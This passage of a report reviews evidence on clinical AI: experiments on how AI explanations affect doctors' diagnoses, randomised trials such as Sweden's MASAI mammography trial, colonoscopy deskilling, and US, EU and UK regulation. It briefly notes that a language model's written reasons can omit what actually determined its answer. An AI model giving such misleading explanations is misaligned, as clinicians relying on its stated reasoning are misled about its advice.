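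Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that they were resilient to it. But the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who switched from their own wrong diagnosis to the model's would also get the same score. The mammography experiment was a much tougher test of resilience, because the radiologists could do the task well.

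The physicians' diagnoses are better evidence that they were cautious. With the model's help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, although the model was right in nearly 80% of cases. The right answer was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, up from 16%, which suggests that many physicians listed the model's suggestion below their own. Their caution prevented some mistakes but also kept them from using much of the model's good advice.

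Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians. The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than when they worked without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08), and this held even when the model was wrong. This would help them judge when to refer a patient to a dermatologist. For lay people, written explanations of wrong answers made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

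### Does the format matter?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a benefit from written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each, with scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 as a short diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

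| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the short diagnosis (p = 0.040). Part of this advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 also diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step. On cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short diagnosis. This difference was not significant, but the comparison used fewer cases and could have missed a real effect. Accuracy was still higher with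 step-by-step reasoning in an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their suggestion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short explanation. Both groups rejected wrong advice far more often than radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses, who adopted its first diagnosis 80.0% of the time. The list may have made radiologists less likely to think of a sixth possibility. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been harder to spot.

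The radiologists also seemed to pay little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they accepted it 90.8% of the time with a correct step-by-step explanation and 94.0% with an incorrect one. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and skipped the reasons, in which case the explanation contributed little to their decision.

The short diagnosis averaged 63 words and sometimes mentioned supporting findings, so it was not a pure black-box answer. The study therefore mainly compares short explanations with long ones. It is still good evidence that two explanations of similar length can have very different effects, since the list of five was much less useful than the step-by-step version and only slightly longer.

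Background information about a tool is another kind of transparency. For *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 American physicians a scenario, in stages, about a fictional tool called MedAssist. The researchers randomly varied the decision, the amount of information about the tool and the tool's recommendation. Some physicians read five sentences about how the hospital used the tool and which records it drew on. Others read ten sentences, which also gave the tool's AUROC and described where and on what data developers had trained it.

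The extra information did not significantly affect physicians' confidence or how much they thought the tool improved care. The type of decision may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, physicians considering an antidepressant prescription trusted MedAssist less than those considering a referral for an attention disorder, and said they relied more on their own examination. The differences were only about 0.2 on a five-point scale.

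Kim and colleagues' result suggests that publishing a model's training data and AUROC may not change what busy doctors think of it, even if the information is useful to whoever buys the software. The result provides little evidence about heatmaps or written reasons, because the researchers did not explain any individual recommendation or measure whether physicians made the right decision. About 4% of the 10,000 physicians sampled took part, in 2023 and early 2024, and doctors have become much more familiar with AI since then.

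*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller German experiment on how the clinical situation affects the demand for explanations. Each of 68 clinicians read one of three scenarios, assigned by the day of the month they were born. On a five-point scale, they rated explainability at 3.92 in emergency triage, 4.47 in intensive care and 4.54 in cancer treatment. Time pressure may have made explanations seem less important in triage, but the scenarios differed in other ways too.

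All the clinicians in the German experiment rated a hypothetical system, and none received an explanation to use. The results from Moldt and colleagues therefore add to the evidence on what clinicians say they want, but cannot show whether an explanation would have improved their decisions. Answers to the three questions that made up the explainability score were also only weakly consistent with one another, especially in the cancer scenario.

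### Expertise and automation bias

Orson Xu, the lead researcher, says the difference between doctors and lay people in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* arises because a doctor can check an explanation against medical knowledge, while a beginner may have to treat the explanation itself as evidence. This is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable.

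Xu, Hu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which makes a better comparison. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the model was right. The adjusted difference was 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

That measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. Each participant saw two or three cases on which the model was wrong. A physician who ignored the model and had the average unaided accuracy of 11.5% would have about a three in four chance of getting all of them wrong, and could then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate without AI. People who are bad at a task will tend to err on the cases the model got wrong, whether or not they follow its advice.

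Other experiments without this flaw also suggest that training protects people from wrong suggestions. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists lost about 37 points of accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, while inexperienced ones lost 60. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation, reports that more training strongly reduced automation bias, but it involved only about 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images.

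The clinicians who gain most from a good model may therefore also be the ones most harmed by its mistakes. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that AI support was especially promising for inexperienced clinicians, but participants' accuracy was 62.5% when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. A hospital using a model to make up for a shortage of specialists should be particularly careful, because it has fewer people who can recognise the model's mistakes.

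### Forming a view before seeing the answer

Doctors might rely on a model less if they had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing its answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to judge each case first or to see the model's answer first. Seeing the answer first raised the share of lay people who deferred to the model by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share rose by 19.0 percentage points, the largest increase for any format.

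Because the order was random, differences in skill are less of a problem for this comparison. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, so each group had only about 19 people, and a 19-point increase amounts to roughly four physicians. Final accuracy after both readings was about the same whichever came first, for both physicians and lay people. The experiment gives some support to the idea that forming a view first reduces deference, but less than the university announcements suggest.

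Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to show the opposite, in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Both findings could hold if early advice has more influence. Showing it early would then help when the model is right and do harm when it is wrong, while asking for the doctor's view first would reduce both the benefit and the harm. The better order would depend on how accurate the model is compared with the doctor, which hospitals often do not know for their own patients.

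Asking doctors to commit first also takes time. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites Bucinca and colleagues, who found that designs that force people to think before accepting advice reduce over-reliance but are less convenient to use. This could be a serious obstacle in emergency departments and intensive care, where staff in the Emory survey cared most that a new system not disrupt their work. The same paper also cites Qazi and colleagues, who found that AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias when doctors used a language model for diagnosis.

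### From vignettes to practice

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases or images that participants judge on a screen. Vignettes let researchers show many people the same wrong answer from a model without endangering a patient. But participants cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. A primary care physician who suspected Lyme disease from a rash would normally ask about tick bites, and the patient's answer might expose the model's mistake whether or not its output came with an explanation.

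The artificial setting could make automation bias look either milder or more severe than it is. Participants are not responsible for a real patient, so they may accept a suggestion they would have checked at work. But they also usually have only one case to consider and no alarms going off, and the experiment shows them the explanation, which a doctor on a night shift may never open.

Vignettes also give people little chance to learn how far to trust a model. Participants typically see a dozen or so cases in one session and may never find out which answers were wrong. Hospital staff who received Epic's first sepsis alerts could learn over several months that most were false, and might then ignore a correct one. Long use can also change doctors' skills, an effect that an hour-long experiment could not find. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in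 which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely.

Even a large effect on diagnostic accuracy may not change what happens to patients. If an explanation leads a doctor to correct the diagnosis of a harmless rash, the treatment may stay the same, whereas one missed melanoma could be fatal. Spitzer and colleagues did not assess how harmful the radiologists' mistakes would have been, so it is unclear how many patients would have benefited from the 12.2-point gain.

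## Randomised trials of opaque systems in patient care

To find out whether patients do better when doctors use an AI system, researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without it. If the groups are large, they will be much alike in everything else that affects the outcome, including things nobody recorded. A difference too big to be chance must then come from the system and how staff used it, and researchers can conclude this without knowing how the system works. The result also includes the effects of doctors following bad advice or ignoring good advice, which researchers otherwise have to study with invented cases.

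A trial measures a system's average effect for the hospitals, patients and software version studied. The system might do worse elsewhere or after an update, and even a very large trial can miss a rare failure.

### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was, as far as its researchers knew, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software changed this for half of the women. Transpara version 1.7 gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist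 read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the marks did not show why an area was suspicious. The researchers asked radiologists to switch the marks on only after reading the images themselves.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

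| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (338 cancers) | 5.0 (262 cancers) |
| False alarms, per 1,000 women | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 6.37 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.96 without it, an increase of 29%. The difference is about 1.4 per 1,000, or one more cancer found for every 700 women screened, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3 per 1,000. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, but the researchers did not measure how long the readings took.

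The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The AI group had about one fewer for every 4,700 women, which could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. This is good evidence that a programme like this one can nearly halve its readings without missing many more cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

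The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and some might never have harmed the woman. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but it would have risen even if all the extra cancers were harmless, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. The types of cancer are more reassuring, since 53 of the 76 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. It will take much longer to find out whether fewer women die.

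These results reflect the combined work of the software and the radiologists. The researchers told radiologists to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 39% of these women. A programme that recalled all of them would have had many more false alarms. The trial also can't show whether the extra cancers were found because of the marks, the scores, or radiologists looking more carefully at scans they knew to be high-risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a smaller gain, about 20%, among the first 80,033 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software better, though chance could also explain the change.

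### Trials that found no benefit

A system can do what its makers promised and still make no difference to patients. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, studied software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. They analysed 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested from five English hospital trusts, and switched the prioritisation on or off at random each day. Prioritisation cut the median wait for a radiology report from 47 hours to 34, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. Patients who had lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

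Woznitza and colleagues think hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays on the spot and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Explaining each AI score would not have made a scanner available sooner. However, the AI's findings were available on every day of the trial, so the result applies only to reordering the queue, not to using AI to read X-rays.

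The second example is a stethoscope that uses AI to detect heart disease. Researchers randomised 205 British general practices, which served 1.55 million adults, to receive the device or continue as usual. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that introducing it did not significantly increase the detection of heart failure. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) attributes this to many doctors not using the device consistently, and reports that it detected more disease when doctors used it as intended. The latter finding is much weaker evidence because doctors' use of the device was not randomised, and they may well have used it when they already suspected a heart problem.

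### Colonoscopy and doctors' unaided skill

More randomised trials have tested AI in colonoscopy than in breast screening, but the colonoscopy results are mixed. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box around possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not.

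Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found almost no difference in detection among 914 patients of experienced German doctors (34.5% with AI, 32.9% without). The trial was too small to rule out a useful gain, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients in each group. They also note that many earlier trials took place in academic centres, with different mixes of patients. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that a much larger American study, covering over 334,000 colonoscopies, found a significant increase in adenoma detection at 42 randomly chosen veterans' facilities that received an AI device.

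Finding more adenomas is only a proxy for preventing cancer. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

Doctors who get used to AI may also become worse without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some colonoscopies. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

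This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that detection with AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Either the software did not make up for the lost skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

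A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before they used AI and 30.0% after they stopped. This study was not randomised either. Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill might be temporary.

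If the Polish result is right, trials in which the same doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others could make AI look better than it is, because the doctors' unaided work may decline. MASAI's radiologists did both kinds of reading, and rolled a die before each session to decide which. There is no evidence that their unaided reading got worse, but comparing it with their results from before the trial would help to rule this out. Unaided skill also matters in practice, since MASAI's software failed to analyse 342 examinations and radiologists had to read them in the usual way.

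### Can proof of benefit replace explanation?

MASAI is about the best case for the view that a randomised trial can justify using a system without an explanation of how it works. The comparison with aspirin was weak for the Pittsburgh pneumonia network, which nobody had tested on patients, but it is much more convincing for Transpara. A hospital near Malmö with the same equipment, software and way of working has good reason to use Transpara, and would learn little more about its benefits from a heatmap.

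The result may not transfer to other settings. The trial used one make of mammography machine in one region, where radiologists recalled few women by international standards, and it did not record race or ethnicity. In countries where only one radiologist reads each scan, there is no second reading to cut. Hernström and colleagues mention two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI in other ways raised detection by only 4–5%. Results from two national programmes are more encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without in Germany, and an increase from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark, though neither comparison was randomised.

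The software also changes faster than trials can evaluate it. A newer version of Transpara, 2.1, went on sale in December 2024, over a year before the MASAI trial of version 1.7 published its main result. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 stored Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. But 11 of those 737 cancers had the top score from the older version and not from the newer one. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would read those scans instead of two. A hospital could not have used the trial to identify the women affected.

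Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a flaw affected one woman in 50,000, the AI group in MASAI would probably have included only one such woman, too few to reveal a pattern. Even a fairly common weakness can be hard to confirm. Radiologists using AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that is often subtle on a mammogram, while those without it found 40. The difference may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23, but a real weakness in detecting these cancers could also explain it.

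Defenders of opaque systems can answer that local checks and monitoring cover much of this without anyone understanding the model. Before an update, a hospital could run the new version on old scans with known outcomes, as Larsen and colleagues did. It could also run a system in shadow mode, on current patients but without showing staff the results. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester did this with chest X-ray software and used the results to choose which findings should count as urgent. The settings they preferred caught 96% of lung cancers, with an estimated specificity of 79%.

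Shadow mode is a good way to check accuracy, but it cannot show whether patients would benefit. The English trial found no benefit from putting suspicious X-rays first, mostly because of what happened after the report. Monitoring also needs large numbers. A centre that screens 20,000 women a year at MASAI's detection rate would expect to find about 127 cancers, but chance could easily produce anything from 105 to 150. If an update made the system miss one in ten of these cancers, the expected number would fall to about 115, and staff would see nothing unusual. Ten such centres that pooled their figures would probably notice within a year. Interval cancers would take longer to reveal the problem, because they appear over the following two years.

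Explanations would not reliably fill these gaps either, because heatmaps revealed little about errors when researchers tested chest X-ray models at new hospitals. A readable model could still help where clinicians know enough medicine to spot a mistake, as they did with asthma. For an image system backed by a trial like MASAI, pooled monitoring looks more worthwhile than explanations.

Few systems have been tested in randomised trials. Of the 691 AI-enabled devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, only six (less than 1%) had randomised trial data in their public clearance summaries. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the summaries leave out trials that finished after a device went on sale. Even so, a hospital that asks for proof of benefit in place of an explanation is unlikely to get either for most devices on the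 American market.

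## What regulators require

American and European regulators mostly require companies to describe a medical AI system, test it and let a clinician overrule it. The law in both places generally doesn't require a company to run a randomised trial, or to explain how its model reasons, before selling the system. Europeans have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but few of those decisions are medical. In 2026, the United States loosened two of its rules and the European Union postponed its main rules on medical AI.

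### Software that escapes FDA review

In the US, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which puts it under the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice) if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
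2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a black-box model to meet. A product that fails it can still go on sale, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

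The four conditions have stayed the same since 2016, but the FDA's reading of them has changed. In guidance issued that September, the FDA (2022) read the third condition strictly. It treated a risk score for a particular disease as a directive, not a recommendation, so software that produced one was a device. The FDA was concerned about automation bias and thought people were more likely to accept a single answer than one shown among several options. But the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment adopted GPT-4's wrong first suggestion far more often when it headed a list of five than when it appeared alone.

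The FDA relaxed this reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One example is software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours, because the doctor would have too little time to review the basis for the prediction. The exempted software is still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules again.

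The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Most of this information describes the model, and a company could provide it for any neural network. The 2022 version of the guidance recommended a summary of the "logic or methods". The 2026 version recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic. At a March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff said the recommendations had not fundamentally changed, but the new wording is easier for developers of opaque models to satisfy.

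One of the FDA's examples shows what would still fail. A tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its label gives its purpose, users and patients. The tool fails for three reasons:

- The doctor cannot tell which information from the record or report it uses.
- The doctor gets no details of how independent the test data were, or of the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity, and so cannot judge whether the results would generalise.
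- The doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

Better documentation would fix the first two. The third calls for some kind of explanation, and a SHAP chart might well be enough. But the guidance includes no test of whether an explanation matches what the model computed, so even a misleading chart might be enough.

FDA staff told the March briefing that a language model may also meet the fourth condition if it lets the professional review the basis for its advice. A model's written reasons can leave out what determined its answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed, but a doctor can still check whether a cited guideline supports the suggested drug. The condition seems to concern that kind of review, so a language model might meet it without anyone knowing how it reached its answer.

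### How opaque devices reach the market

Software that analyses images fails the first condition, so the maker of a chest X-ray network can't avoid FDA review by making the network interpretable. The FDA notes that it has regulated image-analysis software as a device for many years. The same condition excludes software that analyses heart tracings, genetic sequences or the sound of a cough, so the tuberculosis models trained on coughs would be devices as well.

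The FDA can authorise an opaque device, because its routes to market generally don't require a person to be able to follow the model's calculations. Most AI devices use a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the strongest evidence.

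In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist interpreting them, through its De Novo route. The FDA considered a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites, in which the system had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Testing the system in the kind of clinic where doctors would use it gives much better evidence than testing it on stored images. Many other companies have had to provide less evidence, because a 510(k) application can rely on comparison with an older product without a clinical study.

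Opaque models can also change after authorisation. Under guidance from December 2024, the FDA can approve a company's plan for future updates in advance, including how the company will test them. This avoids a new application for every retraining, but makes the quality of the planned tests very important.

In June 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles, which are not binding, list a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic as information to communicate. The words "when available" allow for devices whose logic is not available.

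### The American disclosure rule

Many predictive models run inside electronic health records and are covered by a different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC certifies health-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2023 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring developers to disclose details of their predictive tools, in what became known as AI model cards. The rule took effect at the start of 2025, Healthcare Dive reported.

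Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 items on the card. They include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. None requires an explanation of an individual prediction. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the model cards, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. The cards and the duty to manage risks remain in force until 28 December 2026, when the rule removes both. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged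 investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule.

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the expected savings from the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises others, so the total does not show what the model cards cost.

A large majority of public comments on the issue opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were the staff who choose and monitor a hospital's software. I think these commenters have the better argument. ONC is probably right that doctors ignored the cards, since even ten sentences of background information did little to change physicians' views in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But doctors on a ward don't decide whether the hospital buys a sepsis model, and the staff who make that decision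 need to know what data the developer used and whether anyone has tested the model elsewhere.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers products ranging from hiring software to medical devices, whereas the Royal Society had preferred separate rules for each sector. Under the Act, AI in a medical device is "high-risk" if device law requires an independent body to assess the product. Most software that doctors use for diagnosis or treatment is in this category.

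Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A developer can therefore meet these requirements with an opaque model if users have enough information to interpret its results.

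The Act also requires human oversight. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. Hospitals must assign trained staff to this oversight, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment suggests that the duty to watch for automation bias will be hard to carry out.

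None of these duties yet applies to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. The European Parliament says the duties were delayed so that standards and support could be in place first.

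The European Commission may also reduce the AI Act's duties before they take effect. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Commission can do so where the law on medical devices or other products already contains similar requirements for AI. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Until the duties begin, European hospitals rely on the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. It requires companies to evaluate a device clinically and monitor it after sale, but not to explain how a model reaches its results.

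### The European right to an explanation

The AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public health services. A medical device is covered only if it has one of the listed uses.

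A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation if a triage system sends them to the back of the queue, but probably not if a network that reads X-rays misses their cancer. The duties for systems on the list start on 2 December 2027, and the right is unlikely to be much use before then.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and entitles people subject to them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A decision is not solely automated if a doctor considers the model's advice and then decides. Hospitals usually keep a doctor in charge, so most patients can't use this right to demand an explanation of a model's output.

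In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated score can itself count as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital ward that follows a model's score nearly every time.

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled on what organisations must explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because an automated credit check rated her too risky, and she wanted to know how the agency Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating. The Court held that organisations must give people an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling people how the result would have changed with different data could be enough.

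A black-box model can meet that standard. An analyst could change one value in a patient's record, run the model again and report that the patient would have fallen below the threshold with a lower lactate level. The same check could have exposed the asthma rule in the Pittsburgh network, but it shows only how the model behaves and doesn't establish what would make the patient safer.

The Court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Both cases were about credit, so it is uncertain how judges would apply them to a hospital.

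### The same sepsis score under both systems

Suppose a company sells a neural network that reads vital signs and blood results from a patient's record every 15 minutes, calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100, and alerts a nurse when the score passes 30.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device? | Yes | Yes |
| Why? | It alerts staff to a life-threatening condition | Doctors use its output for diagnosis |
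| Who assesses it before sale? | The FDA | An independent certification body |
| Must a person be able to follow the model? | No | No |
| Main extra rule for AI | Model card, until 28 December 2026 | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 |
| Can the patient demand an explanation? | Not under these federal rules | Perhaps, if it decides emergency triage or staff follow it almost automatically |

The FDA gives a sepsis alert as an example of a device. The alert fails the fourth condition because the decision is urgent, so even a perfectly readable model would fail it. The alert may also fail the first condition because its frequent readings may count as a "pattern", since another of the agency's examples is software that checks hourly heart-rate and oxygen measurements for signs of deterioration.

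Suppose the company removes the alert and sells a version that uses discharge records to predict sepsis over the next year. If this version gave enough information about the basis for its predictions, it might avoid FDA enforcement in the US, but it would probably still be a device in the EU. An explanation therefore helps an American company most when the decision is not urgent.

American hospitals began using AI tools for sepsis before the FDA had authorised any. The agency authorised the first, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, when Epic's first sepsis model had been available for about six years. The FDA had already treated time-critical alerts as devices in its 2022 guidance, but guidance is not binding, and the agency has to decide whether to enforce the underlying law.

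### Britain's national commission

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The MHRA, its medicines and medical devices regulator, applies general device rules from 2002, which let makers of some lower-risk software certify it themselves. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices in use in Great Britain. The MHRA is still considering what the rules for AI should be, according to its page *Regulation of AI in healthcare*.

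It set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on this. A call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). These people and organisations chose to respond, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion in general.

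The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main proposal is that hospitals first use a new model under close supervision, and that the MHRA give it fuller authorisation once it has proved safe and effective in practice. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers put on their cars. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring, a public way to look up a device's safety record, and stronger enforcement powers. It wants patients to know when AI is part of their care.

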